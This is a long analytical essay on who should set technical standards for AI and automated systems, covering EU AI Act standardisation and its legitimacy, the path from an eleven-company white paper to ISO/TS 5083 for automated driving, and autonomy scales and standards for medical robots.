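A better test is whether a newcomer could have provided the same protection in another way. A standard for surgical robots could require the tool to stop within one millimetre, or it could require the brake that established manufacturers already use. Both might protect patients equally well, but the second would exclude a rival with a different but equally good brake. If the committee chose the brake requirement at the manufacturers' urging and without a safety reason, the critics would have a strong case. A newcomer that can't afford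 the tests any safe robot needs has a weaker complaint.

There is still little evidence that strict rules act as a barrier to entry in AI. The subject came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one expert thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That may be true of the largest models, but a start-up that sells software for screening job applicants doesn't have that expense, and the cost of following a standard could decide whether it enters the market. Most interviewees feared the opposite, that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture" and think it accounts for much of the recent concern about capture in other industries too.

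## The view that only public authority can settle such norms

Some critics think that only bodies that answer to the public may decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. They would object to a standards committee making that decision even if every test in its standard worked and nobody had captured the committee, with patients, trade unions and small firms holding as many seats as the large manufacturers.

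Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs through a hiring program, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. On one setting, the program wrongly rejects 5% of the majority (45 people) and 15% of the minority (15 people), for a total of 60. On another, it wrongly rejects 8% of each group (72 and 8 people), for a total of 80. The first setting wrongly rejects fewer people, but the second treats the groups alike. Engineers can measure all these rates correctly and still have no technical reason to prefer either setting.

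Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, call such problems "hard normative questions". Answering one means choosing an interpretation of a concept such as equality or fixing a trade-off between competing interests. They hold that this is normally a job for governments, courts, policymakers and civil society, and that standards bodies lack the political legitimacy to do it.

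Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, had made a similar case against the Commission's first draft. They expected providers to find the Act's general requirements hard to apply directly and to follow the standards instead, so standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would happen. Yet the European Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard. It can object, but the Commission decides whether to keep the standard.

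Veale's separate note, *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, lists choices that the standards' writers would face. One, on human oversight, is whether the operator should see a red warning when a system is only 80% confident in its answer. A well-calibrated system is wrong one time in five at that level, which may be tolerable for sorting photographs but intolerable for matching a face to a police list. A committee that sets the warning threshold makes a value judgement, but Veale argues that if it leaves the threshold to providers, it has not really produced a standard.

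Wider participation might help, and *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends involving all stakeholders directly so that the standards have enough legitimacy. But a consumer group with a seat on a committee has no mandate from consumers, who cannot vote it out if they dislike the result.

### How standards bodies handle political questions

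Laux and colleagues found that standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions and instead refer to norms that others have already agreed on. Their main example is ISO 26000, a text on the social responsibility of organisations. ISO's consumer policy committee wanted a standard that auditors could certify firms against. Another advisory group, with members from business, labour, consumer and environmental organisations, replied that ISO lacked "the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations". ISO published the text as guidance, without requirements.

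JTC 21 cannot fall back on guidance in the same way, because guidance cannot carry the presumption of conformity. But it could write procedural requirements that leave the hard choices open, as ISO/IEC 42001 does by having each organisation define its own requirements for data quality. Under a harmonised standard of that kind, the company that makes the hiring program could pick either setting, document the choice and enjoy the presumption, so the company would have made the political decision.

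In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) see the same difficulty in Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires "appropriate" data practices, including steps against bias. A standard could be too vague to help providers or too rigid for the many uses of AI. The committee could settle the matter itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy, or look for a consensus that may not exist.

Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default". The standard would require providers to run a minimum set of tests and publish the results. People closer to the case, such as regulators, courts and the organisations that use the system, would set the thresholds. The maker of the hiring program would have to report the error rates for both groups, and the employer would choose a setting within the limits of equality law.

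This would give engineers the work they do best, but it would leave some political choice in the standard. If the required tests covered only the total number of errors, nobody would see that one setting rejects minority applicants three times as often. Employers are not public authorities either, so the proposal would satisfy this view only if regulators and courts checked what employers chose.

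The argument may also apply too broadly. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that even ordinary safety standards involve choices about acceptable risk, yet few people want a parliament to vote on the European Standard for toy trampolines. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, set the limit at fundamental rights. They argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with these rights, because a violation depends on the context and a judge has to establish it.

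Some safety rules are hard cases for that distinction. A rule that gives drivers eight seconds to take back control of a car also affects how much risk pedestrians bear, and they never agreed to it. The case for public decision is strongest when a norm determines who bears a loss, and weak when it only sets a definition or a method of measurement.

### The legal argument

Critics of the AI standards also argue that EU law already demands more than the present process offers. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the European Ombudsman relies on this reasoning, which has four steps:

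1. A harmonised standard that the Commission has cited is part of EU law.
2. Under the rule of law, the public's interest in reading EU law can override a standards body's commercial interests.
3. The same principles apply to the drafting of EU law, as well as to the finished text.
4. JTC 21 is drafting texts that will become EU law.

The critics conclude that the drafting must be open, accountable and balanced. For example, they want the public to know who sits on the committee and whom its members work for.

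The argument begins with *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union that arose from a contract dispute over crushed rock. The contract required rock that met an Irish standard, which reproduced a harmonised European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private organisation had written.

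The Court answered that it could. It held that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" because the standard determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers may prove conformity in other ways, but this does not cancel the standard's legal effects. The Court also noted that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the development of these standards.

The ruling helped later critics more than it helped the builder or the supplier. The Court held that the Irish judges did not have to follow the standard on how to prove a breach of contract, or apply the presumption to the sale. But according to *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017), people had assumed until then that technical standards were not EU law. In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control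 and accountability.

*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues for a narrower reading, in which the ruling concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That reading became harder to defend in 2024, when the Court relied on the same classification in a case about access to documents.

The second step comes from that case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). Two organisations had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. Such texts usually cost a few hundred euros each. The Commission refused in January 2019, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it. It held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards' legal effects made them part of EU law.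 It based that interest on the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance.

Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) report in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that ISO and IEC sell standards to pay for their work, and that they responded with a court action of their own.

The critics add the third step themselves. Both judgments concerned finished standards, and the Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman later closed the inquiry, in November 2026, without finding maladministration.

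The European Commission argues that a draft standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. On this view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not EU law, so the 2024 ruling does not require their disclosure. When the Commission gave this answer in February 2026, it had not cited any standard for the AI Act.

This is a sound reading of the two judgments but a weaker defence of closed drafting. A parliamentary bill has no legal effect before adoption either, and nobody thinks that a parliament may therefore debate it in secret. However, the EU treaties expressly require the European Parliament to meet in public, and the critics cannot point to a similar rule for standards committees, so their case for changing the law is stronger than their case that the Commission has broken it.

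The Meroni doctrine may pose a more serious legal problem. It dates from two 1958 judgments and allows EU institutions to delegate only limited discretion to outside bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the courts might treat AI standardisation as an unlawful delegation of the Commission's rule-making power.

The Commission can answer that it controls the process, as the Court stressed in 2016. But it told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements. This division of labour works for a toy's resistance to fire but is hard to apply to the hiring program, where deciding the technical content means making the political choice.

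### What public bodies could do instead

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if no suitable standard has been cited and, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. A product that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

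The advantage is that an identifiable public institution makes the choice. Representatives of the member states vote on the text, people can challenge it in court, and anyone can read it for free. But the European Parliament does not vote on it, so it has a weaker democratic basis than a statute. A firm with an unusual design has less freedom than under a harmonised standard, because it must justify the departure. The Commission can step in only after the ordinary route has failed, when firms may already be waiting for rules. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it had no plans to use Article 41 but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

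Parliament and the member states could also put the details into legislation, as they did in the AI Act's rule on remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Elected politicians adopted this precise oversight norm, but their vote does not show that it is technically sound. The rule adds little protection if the second person routinely trusts the first.

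Legislation is also slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Lewis and colleagues recount that lawmakers had to add provisions for general-purpose models in the meantime. In 1985, Europe moved away from detailed product laws and began to limit legislation to essential requirements, leaving technical details to standards. Davis and Schmidt see clear benefits in that division and admit that criticising it is easier than finding a replacement. However, lawmakers could settle only the few choices that determine who bears a loss and leave the test methods to engineers.

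Guidance from a regulator is the quickest option, and the Commission has said that it might use guidance to fill gaps until the delayed standards are ready. A regulator can revise it within months as systems change. But guidance does not bind the courts and gives no presumption of conformity, so a firm that follows it could still lose a case. Guidance also needs no vote in parliament. If a regulator used it to settle the hiring question, the regulator would be publicly accountable in principle, but most voters would never hear of the decision.

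### Whether public bodies know enough

Supporters of expert drafting reply that officials don't understand the technology well enough and would have to ask the same engineers. But in February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. They could evidently judge the drafts, though writing a technical text takes more expertise than finding fault with one.

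The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, notes that precise standards are hard to develop for a technology as new and complex as AI, and for harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. If engineers do not yet know how to measure such a harm reliably, their expertise is a weaker reason to let them decide how much of it is acceptable.

A public authority can also consult the same experts without letting them decide. The NIH's medical conferences kept advising separate from deciding. An official could likewise ask engineers for the hiring program's error rates, then choose a setting and defend the choice in public.

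A public body would never be completely separate from industry. Officials who depend on companies for information may see only the options that companies bring them, and Stigler developed his theory of capture to explain how the state behaves. Moving the decision to a public body makes someone answerable for it, but does not ensure that the decision will be better or more independent of industry.

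### Four questions that divide the three views

The three views lead to different expectations about how expert texts become rules.

| Question | Supporters of expert drafting | Critics of established firms | Supporters of public decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the first text fix the final one? | No. It supplies a structure, and later reviewers correct its mistakes. | Largely, above all in the clauses that affect firms' costs. | Often on political choices, because reviewers treat them as technical details. |
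| Are the agreed norms technically sound? | Mostly, because the writers know how systems fail. | Only where soundness suits the firms. Elsewhere the norms are weak or describe existing practice. | Perhaps on measurable matters. On rights, they are vague or leave the choice to providers. |
| Who controls the writing? | The people with the most relevant knowledge, many of whom work in industry. | A few employees and consultants of large firms. | Private experts without a public mandate, however balanced the committee. |
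| Can outsiders correct the text? | Yes, through comments, votes and official review. | Rarely, because taking part costs too much and the drafting is hard to observe. | They can comment, but no elected body has the final say. |

Evidence can count fairly directly against the first two views. Supporters of expert drafting would have to explain why a flawed norm passed every review unchanged, and their critics would have to explain why a committee repeatedly overruled its largest firms. The third view is harder to test, because a sound norm from an open committee could still lack a public mandate. But the practical case for it would be weaker if public bodies, given the same decisions, simply copied the experts' text.

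## How a white paper by eleven companies became an ISO specification for automated driving

In July 2019, eleven companies published a white paper on automated cars. ISO has since published two successors, which makes the paper a useful test of whether a first text determines the final one. The first successor, a technical report from 2020, kept nearly all of the companies' structure. The second, a technical specification from 2025, reorganised the material and apparently reduced the companies' main safety goal to one option among several.

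### The companies' text at ISO

About 60 specialists began work in autumn 2018, according to the project's own slides (vbw, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, 2019). They worked for the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler and Volkswagen, the suppliers Aptiv, Continental and Infineon, and the technology companies Baidu, HERE and Intel. The group did not include Waymo, Tesla, Toyota or any organisation of pedestrians or consumers, although Audi claimed the "broadest representation across the industry" in its launch statement.

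*Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) starts from the goal of a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated cars should do less harm on average than human drivers. It adds twelve principles, on matters such as handing control back to the driver, recording data and resisting hackers. The rest of the paper describes how to design and test a car that follows these principles.

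The companies also built on earlier work. They took their goal from a German ethics commission and their principles mainly from publications by public authorities and consumer associations. Their own contribution was to turn this material into an engineering method.

The eleven companies described their white paper as neither a minimum nor a maximum standard, and each reserved the right to do something else. But they planned to propose the next version as an international standard, and on 4 September 2019, nine weeks after publication, they applied to ISO for a technical report.

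ISO published that report, ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, in December 2020. Its contents page follows the white paper closely. Both documents have a chapter called "Systematically developing dependability to support safety by design", then a chapter on testing, an annex of worked examples and an annex on neural networks. The five parts of the white paper's section on cars already in use reappear in the same order, with the same titles except that "security" has become "cybersecurity". The two introductions also open with the same sentence.

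ISO dropped the white paper's section on national and international law and added a list of proposed standards. It also added a second goal, avoiding unreasonable risk, alongside the positive risk balance. Still, the white paper largely determined the ISO text, as critics of established firms would expect. National members had little reason to dispute the wording of a document that contains only information.

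### What the 2025 specification changed

Work on a technical specification began on 11 December 2020, nine days after ISO published the report, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. *Road Vehicle Standardization 2022* (2022), a brochure from Japan's society of automotive engineers, JSAE, describes the report as the specification's starting point and gives 2023 as a possible publication date. ISO published the specification, ISO/TS 5083, in April 2025. The revision took more than four years, compared with less than a year for the companies' original text.

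| | White paper (2019) | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | None; companies may deviate | Information only | Contains requirements, but following it is voluntary |
| Safety goal | Positive risk balance | Positive risk balance and no unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk; risk balance is one example of a criterion |
| Principles | Twelve, in the first chapter | In the main text and an annex | In the main text and an annex |
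| Vehicles | Passenger cars at Levels 3 and 4 | Vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 | Road vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, including trucks and buses but not motorcycles |
| Cybersecurity | One of three main fields | In the title | Out of the title; covered where it affects safety |
| Operation after release | Part of the testing chapter | Part of the testing chapter | A separate clause with requirements |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) contains nine sections of requirements and recommendations. The main text ends on page 38 and is followed by more than a hundred pages of annexes containing background and examples. Judging by the headings, much of the companies' method is now in those examples. The white paper sets out the "capabilities" a car needs and the "elements", such as sensors, that provide them. The specification uses both words under the label "example solution",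 so a developer can use the companies' method or choose another.

Something similar seems to have happened to the positive risk balance. The 2020 report defines the term, but a late draft of the specification from ISO (2024) defines a "risk acceptance criterion" instead. The published version lists "quantitative risk balance" as one of five example solutions under that topic.

The change matters when automated cars are safer on average but more dangerous for some people. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes per billion kilometres, 10 of which injure cyclists, and an automated car causes 60, 20 of which injure cyclists. The car has a positive risk balance but is twice as dangerous to cyclists. Wood and colleagues accepted a slightly worse result only in rare situations, so they might have rejected this car too. In the 2024 draft, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according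 to valid societal moral concepts", a phrase from an older ISO standard on vehicle electronics. This gives cyclists a stronger argument, but the developer will usually be the first to decide what society's moral concepts are.

The original goal was hard to apply in any case. Wood and colleagues report one fatal crash per 228 million kilometres in the United States and one per 661 million on German motorways. A car with one per 400 million would beat the American figure but not the German one. A manufacturer also couldn't realistically prove by test driving that its car beat the German figure. To be 95% confident, it would have to drive about two billion kilometres without a fatal crash, which would take 100 cars almost 23 years of driving day and night at 100 kilometres per hour.

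This makes it important to keep monitoring cars after their release, and Wood and colleagues call this monitoring obligatory. They suggest scoring the risk behind each software or hardware change on a scale of one to four and immediately disabling the affected function at four. The 2025 specification gives monitoring its own clause and adds headings on inspection, repair, crash handling, user training and instructions for the emergency services.

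In 2019 there was no international standard for cybersecurity in cars, so the companies offered their own advice, and ISO added the word "cybersecurity" to the 2020 title. ISO dropped it from the 2025 title, probably because a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, had covered the subject since 2021.

The new scope exempts any system that was in use or under development before publication. In principle this favours established developers, since a newcomer that starts work in May 2025 gets no exemption. But ISO's older electronics standard has a similar clause, and following the specification is voluntary. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the exemption is weak evidence of capture.

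ISO lists a "fully revised scope" and new requirements among the main changes, but it sells the full text, and the free samples end partway through the definitions. Without buying the text, readers can see that there are requirements on validation, but not what they are or whether the principles are still the original twelve. Some sections may also have been completely rewritten under familiar headings.

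According to DIN, the same working group began revising the specification on 1 December 2025, and ISO has registered the new version as another technical specification. The full International Standard that the companies wanted in 2019 is still not close.

### Who led the work

According to JSAE, Germany chairs the working group responsible for the specification and runs its secretariat, and Japan does the same for the subcommittee above it. Six of the eleven companies were German. VDA, the German industry's trade association, also drew up a strategy with its member companies, in the form of a standardisation roadmap for automated driving. This fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that firms do well if they learn of a standard early and present a shared position.

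In 2022 Germany led eight of the subcommittee's 13 working groups, including those on fuses and ignition equipment, so it might well have led this one without any white paper. Its leadership is therefore weak evidence that German carmakers steered their own paper through ISO.

Ward's *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* reports that the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA led the British delegation and contributed to the core of the text. The consultancy now sells training, audits and safety assessments based on the specification. It gains if many companies adopt the specification, whatever it requires, so it has less reason than a carmaker to shape a particular clause in its favour.

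The white paper also had influence outside ISO. SAE International, a US-based engineering society that publishes vehicle standards, listed it among the sources for a common set of safety principles, alongside US government guidance and UN proposals (SAE, 2021).

### The levels of automation

The terms "Level 3" and "Level 4" come from a separate chain of expert documents. In 2012 an expert group at BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, published a report on the legal consequences of automated driving. The report sorted cars by how much the driver still had to do. In January 2014 SAE published a similar scale, J3016, with an extra level at the top.

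| SAE level | BASt term | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver only | Drive |
| 1 | Assisted | Drive, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partially automated | Watch the road while the system steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Highly automated | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Fully automated | Nothing, in the conditions the system is built for |
| 5 | No equivalent | Nothing, wherever a person could drive |

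The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own scale in 2013, but federal policy on automated vehicles adopted SAE's in September 2016. ISO and SAE jointly published ISO/SAE PAS 22736, a publicly available specification, in 2021, and the 2025 specification takes its levels from that document.

This first text has lasted better than the white paper. SAE changed the names and many details, but the BASt group's division of work between driver and machine is still recognisable. A scale is harder to replace than a design method, because every law, contract and standard that uses the numbers would also need to change. A UN document on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists "SAE J3016-2026" among its topics, so revision continues.

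The episode is awkward for people who want public bodies to set such standards, because a regulator dropped its own scale and adopted one from an engineering society. But the expert group that started the process worked at a government institute.

### Why Level 3 relies on the driver

SAE classifies driving systems by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when the system cannot continue. At Level 3, the machine drives and watches the road, and the person is the fallback. If the machine could always act as the fallback too, the system would be Level 4. The driver's duty to take over therefore follows from how SAE defined the levels, and experiments are needed to show whether people can do it in time.

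SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, but lawmakers can make the driver's role a legal duty. Germany did so in 2017 for "highly or fully automated" driving, using the BASt group's terms. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must take over when the system prompts them or when circumstances make it obvious that they should, and they may have broken the law if they miss the prompt.

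ISO calls the person at Level 3 a "fallback-ready user", meaning someone who is qualified to drive and receptive to the system's requests. A driver who falls asleep no longer meets this definition, even though the car may still be travelling at 130 kilometres per hour.

Wood and colleagues addressed this with a principle that the car must perform a manoeuvre to reduce the risk if the driver ignores a request. In their motorway example, the car finally stops in its lane, which is safer than driving on blindly but still not safe. This goes further than SAE, which does not require a Level 3 system to stop the car by itself. However, the companies' wording is stricter about the user than about the system. The user's alertness "must be suitable" for a takeover, while the system "should be able to recognize" it, which in a standard would be only a recommendation.

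### A standard that began outside the carmakers

UL 4600 shows that a carmaker doesn't have to write the first draft of a standard. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting, and UL, a US standards body best known for electrical safety, published the first edition in April 2020. Companies that develop automated vehicles commented on the draft and had votes on the standard's panel.

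UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, but the developer chooses the design and the criteria for passing. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so a developer can't fill a gap in the argument by assuming that a driver will step in. This avoids the Level 3 problem but does not solve it for cars that still depend on a driver.

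The 2025 ISO specification has a section on safety cases, which had no chapter or section heading in the white paper. UL 4600 may have encouraged the change, but railways and nuclear power plants were using safety cases long before it, and ISO's electronics standard already required one. In 2022 JSAE described UL 4600 and the future ISO specification as based on the same two ISO standards.

### What regulators have taken up

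In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the date as 24 June and says the rules are built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is the set of procedures a manufacturer uses to find and control risks.

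The two legal texts are UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a shared UN system, and a global technical regulation under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and China. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the second text requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as well as monitoring after release. It also adopts SAE's term for the real-time work of driving, requiring the manufacturer to show that the system can perform the "entire Dynamic Driving Task".

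The white paper's influence on UN rules is harder to trace. The UN requirements resemble those of the 2025 ISO specification, and JSAE reported in 2022 that people expected the specification to affect UN rules. But the UN requirements also resemble UL 4600, and the UN forum had adopted its own framework for automated vehicles in June 2019, a month before the white paper appeared.

Manufacturers could also reach the UN's drafters without ISO. In December 2025 the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, proposed their own wording for the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists their proposal with others from Australia and Germany and names each sponsor, so outsiders can see who asked for what more clearly than they can from ISO's published samples of the specification.

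The link between standard and regulation is clearer for cybersecurity. JSAE reports that the UN's official interpretation of its 2020 cybersecurity regulation refers to ISO/SAE 21434, and expects almost all future vehicles to use that standard. As with a harmonised standard, a manufacturer that satisfied the regulation another way would have more to explain.

In the United States, SAE's levels have had more legal effect than the other texts. In a 2020 request for comments on a possible safety framework, NHTSA discussed UL 4600 and two ISO standards but did not require any of them. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a developer's safety case and safety management. But NHTSA's crash-reporting order, amended in June 2025, is binding. It sets different reporting duties for Level 2 systems and for Levels 3 to 5, so a company's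 legal duty after a crash can depend on a distinction that an expert group drew in 2012.

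## How far workshop papers shaped the rules for medical robots and medical machine learning

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in *Medical robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, noting that cars had such a scale and medical robots did not. Two months later, in May 2017, the IEC published a technical report on autonomy in medical equipment.

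The editorial and the report on medical robots resemble each other because they came from people working on the same problem at the same time. The editorial did not lead to the report, although those dates might suggest it did. In medical machine learning, some expert groups did help start official work, though they seem to have supplied less of the wording than the eleven car companies did.

### Six levels for medical robots

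The editorial *Medical robotics* (2017) grew out of a one-day meeting that the S&R Foundation and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held at Halcyon House in Washington. Its acknowledgements date the meeting to 1 February 2016, but Halcyon's notice gives 31 January 2017, six weeks before the editorial appeared on 15 March.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example in the editorial |
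|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The device follows the user's commands | A remotely operated surgical robot |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The person has continuous control, and the robot guides or steadies | A robot that keeps a tool within set limits |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The person starts a task and watches, and the robot performs it | Stitching along a line that the surgeon indicates |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes strategies, and the person chooses or approves one | A powered leg that senses how its wearer wants to move |
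| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot needs no person | A robot surgeon, which the authors called science fiction |

The scale is rough. At Level 3, a person is supposed to approve the robot's strategy, but the powered leg adjusts itself without its wearer's direct attention.

Most of the twelve authors were engineers at universities and children's hospitals. They also included the head of a neurosurgery division, a White House fellow and a science fiction writer. None listed a job at a robot manufacturer, the FDA or a patients' group. The first author, Guang-Zhong Yang of Imperial College London, was the journal's editor, and its publisher, AAAS, had co-organised the meeting. Journals don't usually send editorials to outside reviewers, so the scale may have had no independent check. But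 the authors presented it only as "one possible framework" to stimulate discussion.

According to The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017), Yang thought classifying robots by level was necessary to overcome "regulatory, ethical and legal barriers", because it would help show how much scrutiny each robot needs.

In the United States, most surgical robots reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is much stricter. The editorial puts the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. These figures come from a survey published by the device industry's trade association. The editorial also gives times of 10 months and 54 months, but these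 are not comparable because the first runs from filing to clearance and the second from first contact with the FDA to sale.

The authors also saw a legal gap at Level 5 and possibly Level 4, where a robot would in effect practise medicine. The FDA regulates devices but leaves medical practice to the profession. They suggested that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical establishment licensed the robot, as it licenses human surgeons.

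### The committee that started first

When the editorial stated that no levels existed for medical robots, an international committee had been working on the question for almost six years. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC TR 60601-4-1, 2017) goes back to a group on personal care robots that ISO started in October 2006. A study group on medical robots, with experts from nine countries, followed in 2009. ISO and IEC then formed a joint working group, which first met in Los Angeles in June 2011. The committee also had to circulate a draft and hold a vote before publication, so the editorial came too late to be the report's source.

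The IEC report did not obviously influence the editorial either. The editorial's five references include SAE's driving scale but no IEC document, although SurgRob's *Autonomy for surgical robots*, a blog post from March 2017, called the editorial's levels "very much in line" with the IEC report.

The two texts also measure autonomy differently. The committee began with ISO's definition of autonomy as the ability to perform tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". It then defined the degree of autonomy as a "taxonomy based on the properties and capabilities" of the equipment that relate to autonomy, a phrase that Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, quote. That wording tells an engineer very little. The practical part is a division of any task into four functions:

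1. Monitor the patient and the equipment.
2. Generate options for what to do.
3. Select one of them.
4. Execute it.

When a robot mills bone for a knee implant, for example, the software generates a cutting plan, the surgeon selects the plan by approving it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon and robot both monitor the work.

If each function belongs either to the person or to the machine, there are 16 combinations, so a scale from 0 to 5 has to merge many of them. A machine that plans a cut for a surgeon to make and one that makes a cut the surgeon planned each perform one function, but they can fail in very different ways.

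The drawback of the extra detail is that two manufacturers could describe similar robots in terms that a hospital cannot compare. The report offers three methods of classification, which it calls descriptive, binary and weighted. According to *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019), the report has no way to convert a result from one method into another.

According to Chinzei, one of the report's most important messages is that a higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean higher risk. One of the report's worked examples is the automated defibrillator, which automatically determines whether a collapsed person needs a shock. This makes it safer in a railway station, where the bystander using it probably can't read a heart trace.

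On oversight, the report says manufacturers should consider whether the operator would notice a malfunction and have time to react. This advice draws on aviation, where airlines often introduced automation as a safety measure, but it sometimes contributed to fatal crashes. The report contains only guidance. The committee thought the technology was too new for general standardisation and ruled out using the text as a basis for test procedures.

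### A surgical robot standard without autonomy

The binding requirements came from another joint group of ISO and IEC, which began work in 2015. *IEC 80601-2-77 Ed.1 Medical electrical equipment*, a note by Japan's medical device regulator, PMDA, records a committee draft in 2017 and two meetings on later drafts in 2018. It also records that PMDA attended the international meetings. IEC published the standard, IEC 80601-2-77, in 2019.

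The standard covers "robotically assisted surgical equipment". It avoids the term "surgical robot", partly to emphasise that the machines assist surgeons rather than replace them. It contains no requirements specific to autonomy. Chinzei, who led the project but wrote in a personal capacity, explained that "we need more experience" before putting such requirements into a mandatory standard.

The project leader cited the 2017 editorial in the same passage, as an example of recent interest in autonomous robots. So he knew the six levels, and the committee still published a standard without them. This is better evidence against the editorial's influence than the dates, since the committee had two years to use the scale.

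The new standard does contain a concrete rule on oversight. The general standard for medical electrical equipment lets a manufacturer control some hazards from moving parts by having an operator continuously watch the movement and react to danger. But in keyhole surgery, the surgeon is looking at a camera image from inside the patient and can't see whether a robot arm is about to trap somebody's hand. The new standard therefore allows an assistant surgeon or a nurse to watch the movement outside the body.

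People learn about this kind of problem by working in operating theatres, which supports the case for involving specialists. It also gives a nurse a safety duty, and the manufacturer would have to test whether nurses can perform that duty reliably while passing instruments.

### Where the editorial's levels took hold

The editorial had far more success among researchers. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) adapted the editorial's scale and other researchers' later versions of it to classify 49 robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. It put 42 (86%) at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. One researcher screened nearly 38,000 database records by hand, so a second reader might have decided some borderline cases differently.

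*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) calls the adapted scale the most widely adopted classification of its kind. But researchers don't always mean the same thing by the same level. Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at Level 1 and reserve Level 0 for operations without a robot. Many of the 42 robots at Level 1 would probably drop to Level 0 on the original scale.

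The disagreement also affects more autonomous machines. Lee and colleagues rate a bone-milling robot at Level 3, because the surgeon approves its plan and watches it cut. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) describes the same division of work and calls it Level 4. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at Levels 4 and 5 could need premarket approval. If the FDA made that a rule, how the scale was read could decide whether a company faced the $31 million route or the $94 million one.

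It would also be hard to match scrutiny to danger under a rule of that kind. One of the three robots at Level 3 harvests hair follicles for transplants. The da Vinci system is at Level 1, although surgeons use it for operations inside the chest and abdomen, where a mistake can kill the patient. Lee and colleagues accept that risk ultimately depends on the procedure and want future work to combine the levels with the surgical context.

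### What regulators use instead

No regulator appears to have adopted the editorial's levels in its rules. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026) calls the six-level scale a "regulatory and technical reference frame", but the word "regulatory" is hard to support.

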